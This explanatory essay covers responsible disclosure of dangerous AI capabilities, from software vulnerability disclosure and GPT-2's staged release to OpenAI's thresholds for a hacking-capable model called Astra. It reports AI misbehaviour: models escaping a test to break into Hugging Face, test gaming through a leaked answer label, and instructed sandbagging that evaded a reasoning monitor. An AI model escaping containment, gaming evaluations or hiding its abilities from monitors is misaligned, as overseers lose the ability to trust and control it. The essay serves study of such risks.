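# Responsible Disclosure of Dangerous AI Capabilities, and How It Differs from Hype

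## What responsible disclosure of a dangerous capability means

Responsible disclosure of a dangerous AI capability means telling the people who need to know about it, in an order and at a level of detail that lower the risk. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm if a person misused it or if the model acted without authorisation. In 2026 the leading example is breaking into well-defended computers. The company that built the model usually learns of the capability first, from its own tests, and has to decide what to tell governments, other companies and the public. The company also has the model to sell, so its warning reaches customers and investors as well as the people at risk, and critics often dismiss such warnings as hype.

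The term "responsible disclosure" comes from computer security, where researchers have long had to decide how to handle a software flaw that nobody else knows about. OpenAI applied the term to a language model in 2019, and AI developers still follow the security field's procedure for individual software flaws that their models find.

### How computer security handles a flaw

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw in software reports it privately to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that maintains the software, before making the flaw public. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the usual process in six phases. First, a finder, often an independent researcher, discovers the flaw. The finder then reports it to the vendor. The vendor checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is. Next, the vendor writes and tests a patch. The vendor and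 finder then publish an advisory describing the flaw and the fix. Finally, the people who run the software install the patch. If the vendor does not answer, or if many products share the faulty code, the finder can ask for help from a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

A vendor under no pressure can leave a flaw open indefinitely, so many people who find flaws set a date for publishing them. Project Zero is a Google team that searches for zero-days, flaws unknown to the people who maintain the software. From 2021 it gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch and users another 30 to install it. In November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team was dropping the extra 30 days immediately and would cut the 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated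 vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the AI company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports the company sends in January 2027.

AI prompted both changes. If one model can find a flaw, another probably will too, so Anthropic no longer expects flaws to stay private for months. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, which defeats the purpose of withholding details while users update. Valsorda (2026) goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, arguing that maintainers no longer owe finders prompt replies and public credit. Finders earned these by offering rare insight and keeping it quiet, but neither is worth much now that anyone can run a model as good as almost any security researcher. Project Zero and Anthropic still keep a private period, and vendors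 told Project Zero that cutting it abruptly would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers.

CERT/CC and many other organisations avoid the phrase "responsible disclosure" because each side defines "responsible" by its own values. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* explains that the vendor thinks it irresponsible to publish a flaw before a patch exists, while the finder thinks it irresponsible to fix the flaw slowly. "Coordinated" describes a procedure without judging whether anyone acted responsibly. The objection to "responsible" is stronger in AI when a company uses the word for its own disclosure, because the company is then judging its own conduct.

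### Where the comparison with software fails

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing dangerous knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing a software flaw often does, because a vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so publication gives them little. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming the same of their own field, because AI misuse tends to exploit human habits. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice, which a vendor can't fix with an update.

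A hacking capability is closer to the software case, but the resemblance is only partial. When a model finds a flaw in a web browser, its developer can report the flaw and the vendor can fix it, but the model can still find others, however many are patched. The developer can restrict its own model, though not a competitor's. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, or give it only to selected users in a restricted release, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

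Secrecy protects less when competitors are close behind. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have the skill to use a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it. Fewer people remain in that zone as more groups become able to build an equally capable model. Shevlane and Dafoe still reject the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway. Every group could offer it, so researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Issuing a warning also limits how much a developer can hide. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, observed that the hard part of a new technology is often showing that a problem can be solved at all, and even a warning with no technical detail can reveal this to rivals.

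The last difference is that when an AI developer discovers a danger in its own model, the finder and the vendor are the same company. Project Zero's deadline has force because the finder will publish whether or not the vendor is ready. The AI developer collects the revenue from the model and chooses when to announce any danger, and no outsider has the findings and a deadline for publishing them. One advantage over the software case is that the developer can keep the dangerous product off the market, but that depends on its own judgement and goes against its commercial interest.

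### Five choices in any disclosure

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, named the underlying problem. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The hazard may lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, in a general idea, or simply in drawing attention to something people could already have known.

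Publishing everything and saying nothing are therefore the two ends of a range. A developer has to choose what to say, to whom, when and in how much detail, and what action to take alongside the disclosure. CERT/CC treats audience, timing and amount of information as separate decisions even for a single software flaw, and Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues make the same point about AI models in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*.

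A developer first has to decide what to disclose. It might report that a model has passed one of its capability thresholds, the levels of ability it set in advance as triggers for stronger safeguards, or that the model broke into a particular product. These claims need different evidence. The audience might be a government agency, the maintainers of the affected software, a rival developer or the public. Some information can also be released before the rest, as in a Project Zero trial that Willis (2025) announced. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but it holds back the technical details until later.

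Action is the choice companies most easily neglect. CERT/CC cautions that telling the public about a problem without offering a remedy can give attackers the advantage. Wasil and colleagues describe a case from biology in which scientists handled all five choices with care. In 2012, the scientists discovered a new strain of a highly lethal nerve toxin. They published the discovery without the genetic sequence, which they gave to colleagues who could use it to develop an antitoxin.

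One argument for starting with a small audience and few details is that a developer can share more later but cannot take back what it has shared. Wasil and colleagues treat this as a reason for caution when the consequences are unclear. The argument is weaker when competitors are a few months behind, because defenders who are not told cannot recover the time they could have spent preparing.

### Hype, and warnings that are also good for business

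Hype is a claim about a technology that goes beyond the evidence and benefits whoever makes it. A warning that brings in customers is therefore not hype if the evidence supports it. If someone exaggerates a warning but has nothing to gain from it, that is a mistake rather than hype.

Real dangers attract hype too. Finders have given some software flaws memorable names, such as Heartbleed and Spectre. CERT/CC's *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention* notes that a name does not make a flaw technically more dangerous. But the name brings publicity, often out of proportion to the flaw's severity, which can push vendors to prioritize that flaw over others.

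A warning is true if the model is as dangerous as claimed, sincere if the people issuing it believe it, and good for sales if it attracts customers. All three can easily hold at once, because the dangerous skill is often the one customers want. A model that finds flaws human experts missed threatens a bank's software, but it is also a tool the bank would pay for. Ingram reached a similar view in *Anthropic’s new Mythos model*: Anthropic may oversell its models to justify its valuation, and this one may still be as dangerous as the company claims.

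A commercial motive is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, but a cautious discloser withholds that evidence. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* says that one perceived benefit of publishing a flaw in full is that other researchers can reproduce and confirm it, which a partial disclosure may not allow. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell an AI company that withholds details for good reasons from one that has no details to give.

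### GPT-2

OpenAI met this difficulty with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in the text of eight million web pages. Given an opening line, it could often continue for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced the model on 14 February 2019. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version for researchers to try, but withheld the training code, the data and the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. The company called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

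In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, putting out larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | Other developments |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI withholds the full model, code and data |
| May | 355 million | Selected partners in AI and security receive the two larger versions |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI has spoken with more than five groups that replicated GPT-2 |
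| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI releases the full model and a tool for detecting its output |

Researchers gathered some useful evidence during the intervals. In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. In November, OpenAI reported that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version's. The small difference made the company more willing to release the full model. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 generate propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detection tool also caught only about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

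Little actual misuse appeared. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The following year, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the successor model GPT-3, reported on longer monitoring of forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. OpenAI had found plenty of talk about misuse after the first announcement, but fewer experiments since then and no successful deployments. The talk rose and fell with media coverage of language models, which suggests that publicity drew some of the interest.

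The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard reported that many academics in the field thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for media attention. He disagreed about the model and was undecided about the secrecy. He estimated that anyone with about $100,000 could build an equivalent, so withholding it would give people a couple of months to prepare but would not stop well-funded propagandists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had let journalists try the full model before academics could, and had published a list of general risks instead of a proper assessment. It also rejected the term "responsible disclosure" because no vendor could fix the problem and OpenAI had not yet given a date for a full release.

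That last complaint became much weaker in November, when OpenAI completed the staged release it had promised. Defenders of the decision can cite the nine months of study, the partners' experiments and the orderly completion of the release. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had taken a similar approach with a model called Grover.

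Both sides still cite the absence of GPT-2 misuse. Sceptics take it as evidence that the danger never existed, while supporters see the staged release as a small precaution against a danger that nobody could yet measure. Withholding the model cannot explain the absence of misuse, since the full version had been public for about six months when OpenAI reported no successful deployments for misuse. But the original worry was not necessarily unreasonable. OpenAI had presented it as uncertain in February 2019, before the first studies of how readers responded to the model's text.

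## How a developer decides that a model is dangerous

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it had no published standard for when a model is too dangerous to release. Developers now set such standards in advance in safety frameworks, which are published policies that set capability thresholds and state what follows when a model reaches one. OpenAI issued its first framework in December 2023. It used a later version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), to judge Astra, the first model it has placed at its highest level for hacking ability.

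### From threat model to threshold

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who or what could cause severe harm with an AI system and how. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company tracks a danger closely only if the route to harm is plausible, tests can measure the ability involved, and existing tools could not do the same damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to stop once it has begun. Three areas currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

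Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases a risk that already exists, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. It needs safeguards even during development, because an intruder could steal it or it could act without authorisation inside the company. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

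- It can find zero-days and write working exploits (methods of attacking through a flaw) "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

A hardened system has extra defences that limit what an attacker can do with any one flaw. Neither condition contains a number, so OpenAI must judge how many systems count as "many" and how much protection counts as "hardened". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold for hacking vague and the Critical one extremely high. Less than seventeen months after publishing that wording, OpenAI announced that a model had met it.

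### From test results to a verdict

OpenAI begins with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that a computer can score. It decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. For a set of 322 virology questions, that score is 31%, which only about a fifth of human experts beat. Astra scored 56%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests, abilities and risks.

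A benchmark only approximates the dangerous ability described in the threat model. OpenAI can therefore order what it calls a deep dive, in which specialists try to get the model to perform the actual dangerous task, or outside evaluators run longer studies.

All these tests need to measure the most that a determined attacker could get from the model. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score badly because it refuses, even if it has the knowledge. OpenAI's policy is to test a version that rarely refuses, on the most powerful settings and with the best available tools, or to correct for refusals afterwards. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% mark, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. The company still treats its results as a lower bound, since somebody else may find better tools or prompts.

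The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. It weighs all the evidence, including how reliable each test is, rather than relying on a single score. The panel then recommends safeguards, OpenAI's top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside experts can advise but cannot vote.

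According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

### "Has reached" and "cannot rule out"

A developer that announces a model "has reached" a threshold is claiming to have evidence that the model has the ability. If it says it "cannot rule out" the threshold, it is claiming only that its tests have not shown that the model lacks the ability.

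The weaker claim can be enough to justify acting. OpenAI can move a model to more secure computers and move it back a month later if the alarm was false, but it cannot recover a stolen copy. At the Critical level, the danger also begins inside the company. Waiting for certainty would leave the model under weaker security during the weeks when staff are testing how well it can carry out attacks. OpenAI therefore committed to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal verdict.

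When a developer says it can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, almost nothing can refute the claim. A critic would have to show that the model lacks the ability, and failed attempts to elicit it never quite do so, because the testers may have had too little time or the wrong tools. Poor testing even makes the claim easier to defend, since a company that has run no tests can't rule out anything. Readers therefore learn little about the danger from the claim unless the developer also publishes the results that prompted it.

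OpenAI had issued early warnings before Astra. In June 2025 it cautioned that its models were approaching the High level in biology, and the next month it rated ChatGPT Agent as High. That December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High for hacking. OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026. The forecasts look accurate, although OpenAI also assigned the ratings. The biology rating is still a precaution more than a year later. OpenAI wrote that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion about Astra.

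### Astra, from warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. OpenAI was moving Astra to isolated test environments with restricted network access, encrypting the model, and monitoring everything it did as an agent. It was also pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new rules. Axios observed in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking.

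In the announcement, OpenAI quoted the threshold in full but gave no scores, named no tests and did not say which of the two conditions Astra might meet. Withholding some of this was easy to justify, because details of unpatched flaws help attackers. A score on a public benchmark would not have revealed those details, and OpenAI published one on 1 September. Until then, readers knew what OpenAI was doing about the danger but could not judge whether the danger was real.

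On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work with Astra. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. New monitoring software would alert staff to suspicious activity, and they would have to pause the run unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

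Astra's test results were only part of the reason for the pause. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and OpenAI later said it had used the two weeks after that incident to secure its training systems. The framework calls for more than a two-week pause once a model is Critical, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new security rules, and it still described Astra as only possibly Critical. Anthropic saw no need for a similar step, saying that its guardrails already prevented the behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

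News coverage that day presented a possible risk as a confirmed one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a Critical risk. OpenAI itself wrote that day that the model might meet the Critical threshold, based on preliminary evidence.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, and on 3 September the company released it as GPT-6 Astra. The framework allowed this because a Critical rating calls for stronger safeguards but does not ban release. OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient, and the company at first limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. As part of its evidence, the company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving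 forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters and monitoring were meant to catch the requests Astra did not refuse. OpenAI published the full system card, with the outside evaluators' results, on the day of release, so the public could not examine it beforehand.

### What the tests found

The published evidence combines OpenAI's benchmarks with tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. In the table, "Sol" is GPT-5.6 Sol.

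| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (public) | Turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, given a description and the patch for each | Astra 100% |
| Newer internal version | Do the same with 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ends | Astra succeeded far more often than Sol |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 program files function without seeing their source code | Astra 99.2%, Sol 68.7%, in up to four attempts |
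| Sandbox Bench (internal) | Break through 22 pieces of software resembling those in OpenAI's own systems | Astra 10, Sol 1 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, in 226 challenges | Astra 86, Sol 34 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out 10 long attacks in simulation | Astra solved 9 at least once, Sol 6 |

The perfect score is the least informative of these results. ExploitBench pools five attempts at each flaw, so 100% means that Astra fully succeeded at least once on each, and the target is only one component of a browser. Some of the flaws were also probably in Astra's training data. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from the following year, and exploited that one instead. OpenAI acknowledged that the score might be inflated, and had built the newer set for this reason. On that set,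 Astra also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

The expert assessments most closely matched the threshold's wording. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, some common research tools and a goal. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In the operating system, it found several previously unknown flaws and, within 12 hours, used one to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

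These times also show why a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a capability. If the browser test had ended after one day, OpenAI would have recorded a failure.

Irregular's findings are more mixed. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. Both sets of results can be right, because the testers may have used different targets, time limits and definitions of "hardened". Together they are strong evidence that Astra can break into some well-defended systems without guidance. They are weaker evidence that it can break into "many", because OpenAI described only two such systems in its expert assessments. The Critical rating is a defensible judgement on a loosely worded threshold, but a stricter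 reader could have concluded only "cannot rule out".

### How the tests can mislead

Leaked material makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Besides the flaws Astra remembered from training, OpenAI found a leak inside a biology test it has since retired. Some interim versions of the model used a label that the test's designers had left in the software to work out how many answers were correct. Newer material solves the problem only until the next model trains on it.

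Saturation, when models score so high that a test no longer separates them, is a problem even without leaks. Axios reported that OpenAI's models went from 27% on one set of hacking exercises in August 2025 to 76% in November. By the time of Astra, OpenAI had retired its internal exercises of this kind because they were saturated. ExploitBench is now saturated too, since Astra scored 100% even on the lowest setting tested and a stronger model could not score higher. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, nevertheless lists that score among the model's achievements.

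Harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Canal would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models increasingly do so, which leaves evaluators unsure how they would act unobserved. The worst case for a capability test is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI examined this by telling Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading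 its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

The experiment shows that Astra can hide its ability on request, but it is not evidence that Astra does so unprompted. Sandbagging also cannot explain the Critical verdict, because a model cannot fake an attack that works. But if OpenAI can't detect sandbagging, a low score is weaker evidence that a model is safe, and it becomes harder to rule out that the model is dangerous.

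Outside evaluators could catch some of these errors if they had enough time. Several told Axios that they now get days to test a model before release, down from weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. When the UK's AI Security Institute studied whether Astra could evade monitoring, the short testing period limited its analysis, and the institute could not complete the tests in which Astra would have worked as an agent.

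Chan attributes these constraints to companies granting access voluntarily, which means evaluators "have to stay on their good side". In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot that brings four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, into the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot should ease the shortage of access, though OpenAI still decides which groups to admit.

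### Thresholds that a company can rewrite

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold and has already changed it once. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model qualified if it could find and exploit zero-days "across all software projects". The 2025 version made this condition easier to meet by requiring zero-days in only "many" hardened critical systems. It left the alternative condition, about novel attack strategies, unchanged. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests suggest that it would not have met the older zero-day standard.

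OpenAI's rules for handling a model it judges dangerous have become more flexible. In 2023 it ruled out releasing any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. Since 2025 it has asked whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more to its own judgement. It may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the rival's release, announce the change publicly, and establish that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and it would still have to be more protective than the rival.

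Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the revised framework. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, concluded that nothing the company says about safety is "carved in stone". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments but was glad it had updated the document at all. OpenAI had also stopped testing models for how well they persuade people. One safety researcher thought this reasonable because that danger is hard to measure before release.

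Some revision of thresholds is unavoidable, since nobody in 2023 could describe precisely what a model of 2026 would do. The timing matters more, because a developer that revises a threshold while a model is approaching it has an obvious interest in where the new one is set. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI could no longer rule out that level for Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework.

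Anthropic also changed its rules in February 2026, withdrawing a commitment to pause the training of models whose capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. According to Axios, Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if less careful developers carried on.

A threshold shared by the whole industry would address that argument and would be harder for any one company to move. In November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had proposed common limits on AI development, with perplexity as the shared measure. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for common safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores for better predictions. It doesn't depend on anyone's definition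 of "hardened", but it doesn't measure whether a model can break into a browser, so developers would still need to test for dangerous abilities directly.

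## Who is told, when and in how much detail

A developer whose tests suggest that a model is dangerous has to decide whom to tell. No single vendor can remove a dangerous capability the way it could patch a software flaw, and the people who could prepare for it might work at a cybersecurity agency, a rival AI company or a firm that sells synthetic DNA. Two proposals from 2024 describe how the information could reach them.

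### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

After interviewing 66 experts, O'Brien and colleagues adapted coordinated vulnerability disclosure to AI in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). They call these capabilities "dual-use" because many of the dangerous ones can also help defenders.

The system has three roles. The finder, who discovers the capability, is usually the developer but could be an evaluator the developer has hired, a government tester or an independent researcher. The coordinator receives the finder's report, decides how urgent it is and passes it to the defenders, who can act on it. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and DNA manufacturers. The aim is to give them as much time as possible before the public, and therefore attackers, hear of the capability.

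O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to place the coordinator inside the US government and require developers to report to it. They estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, mostly from five to ten companies at first. Companies would send all their reports to the coordinator, and whichever agency knew the subject would respond. If no agency did, as might happen with a model that copies itself without permission, the coordinator would lead the response until it found someone better suited to lead.

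They illustrate the system with an invented case:

1. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure without human help.
2. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.
3. CISA confirms the result with its own tests and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile the developer tightens security around the model.
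4. Federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in several infrastructure sectors, and the operators patch them.
5. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with minimal effect.

The good outcome depends on that year. Competitors are now often only months behind, and a patch protects nobody until the operator installs it. The scenario also assumes that CISA can test the model itself, which the paper only recommended in 2024. Still, the fourth step has a real counterpart in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave organisations Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. Anthropic chose the participants, rather than a public coordinator.

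A central office would hold a list of the most dangerous things AI can do, which spies would want to steal, so O'Brien and colleagues advised that it collect only what it needs to route each report. Vague definitions could also flood it with reports. Companies might report everything if they fear punishment for silence, or nothing if they fear legal exposure. A system that reacts to sudden leaps could miss a danger that grows a little with each model, so several of the experts wanted continuous monitoring.

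### Different information for different recipients

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses on what a developer should report and who should see it. It divides the information into three categories.

| Category | Examples from cybersecurity | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training data, hardware, location of data centres | Government only |
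| Risks and harms | Test results, break-ins, evidence that a model can find and exploit flaws | Government, other developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Access controls, encryption, staff screening | Government, other developers, independent experts |

The division protects trade secrets. A rival could learn that a model had found new software flaws without learning how the developer trained it. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, since a technique for making a model safer may also reveal how the model works.

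Only developers that contribute information would receive it from others. This would give companies a reason to join and prevent them from benefiting from competitors' disclosures without making their own. To protect a company's reputation, some reports would be shared with other developers without its name, but governments would see the name. Anonymity would be weak because so few companies lead the industry, and the tests described in a report could also reveal its source.

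Developers would report near misses as well as actual harm. Other companies could then learn from a failed safeguard before anyone gets hurt, but a company has little incentive to admit to a failure nobody else noticed. A legal duty to report test results could even discourage rigorous testing. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggested protecting companies from liability for what they report and penalizing misreporting. They left the timing open. A developer might report a fixed number of weeks before release, or whenever a model passes a capability threshold.

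The general public receives nothing directly under this plan and hears last under O'Brien and colleagues' plan. That makes sense for an unpatched flaw, but it also means the public would depend on officials and invited experts to notice when a company was understating or overstating a danger.

### What exists in 2026

Finding dangerous capabilities is the most developed part of either plan, since developers and outside evaluators already test models for them. Developers have also written plans for responding to danger, as O'Brien and colleagues recommended. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers model reporting and incident response.

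AI companies can warn one another through an information-sharing agreement brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) asked the members to publish how much they use it.

No office is responsible for receiving reports of any dangerous capability, from whoever finds it, and getting them to the right defenders. In 2024 the US Commerce Department collected some reports from developers under an executive order by President Biden, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some newer laws and codes set reporting deadlines, but mainly for incidents. Without a coordinator, each developer decides whom to tell, and an agency or company it leaves out may hear nothing.

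### How much detail to give

A detail helps defenders only if they can act on it. A bank that learns that a model can break into web browsers can install updates faster and watch its network more closely without seeing the attack itself. The browser's engineers need the working attack because they have to reproduce the flaw before they can fix it. An attacker would gain far more from the working attack than from the news that one exists. The same finding can therefore justify a full report to the engineers, a short warning to the bank and a sentence to the public.

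According to O'Brien and colleagues, secrecy delays attackers when they do not know that the capability exists or cannot get a model that has it. Once they have both the knowledge and a model, secrecy mainly hurts defenders. A developer can change this balance in three ways, all of which have drawbacks.

Delaying disclosure helps if it gives defenders time to finish something useful, such as a patch. Otherwise it only postpones the danger, and everyone who hasn't been told stays exposed during the delay.

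**Redaction**, or leaving out part of a report, works when attackers need the missing part and defenders do not. It fails when a skilled reader can work out what was left out. It also makes the report's claims harder for outsiders to check.

**Tiered access** gives the sensitive details only to people who can use them. Independent experts can then check the evidence without everyone seeing it. But somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a small hospital may have more to fear from an attack than a large bank yet be less likely to be given access. Every extra recipient adds a chance of a leak. If each of 50 recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking the details, there would be only about a 60% chance of them staying private.

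### Two warnings from chemistry and biology

In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory that specialises in protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak at a conference of scientists and disarmament experts. The organisers wanted to know how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's researchers had never seriously considered the question. They experimented with their own software, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it scored as likely to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX, and others were new.

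The conference audience heard first, followed by the public in March 2022, when Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published a three-page comment, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The researchers had not made any of the molecules or investigated how to make them, so the comment contained no recipe. Software had only predicted that the new molecules were toxic, and a would-be poisoner would still have had to obtain the ingredients and carry out dangerous chemistry.

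Redaction could only partly reduce the risk, because the idea itself was hazardous. A reader with the right skills could learn from the comment that the experiment was worth trying. But the many companies with similar software were best placed to prevent misuse, and they needed to hear the idea too. Urbina and colleagues had no vendor to approach and no patch to wait for, so a longer delay would have achieved little. They proposed precautions for the field, including restricted access to models and a hotline for reporting misuse to the authorities. The argument for publication is fairly strong, though it rests on a guess that careful companies acting on the news would outnumber malicious chemists doing the same.

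A team led by Microsoft had better options. Many companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for the genes of dangerous proteins. In 2023 the team discovered that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of known toxins that the software often missed. Like Urbina and colleagues, the team worked only on computers.

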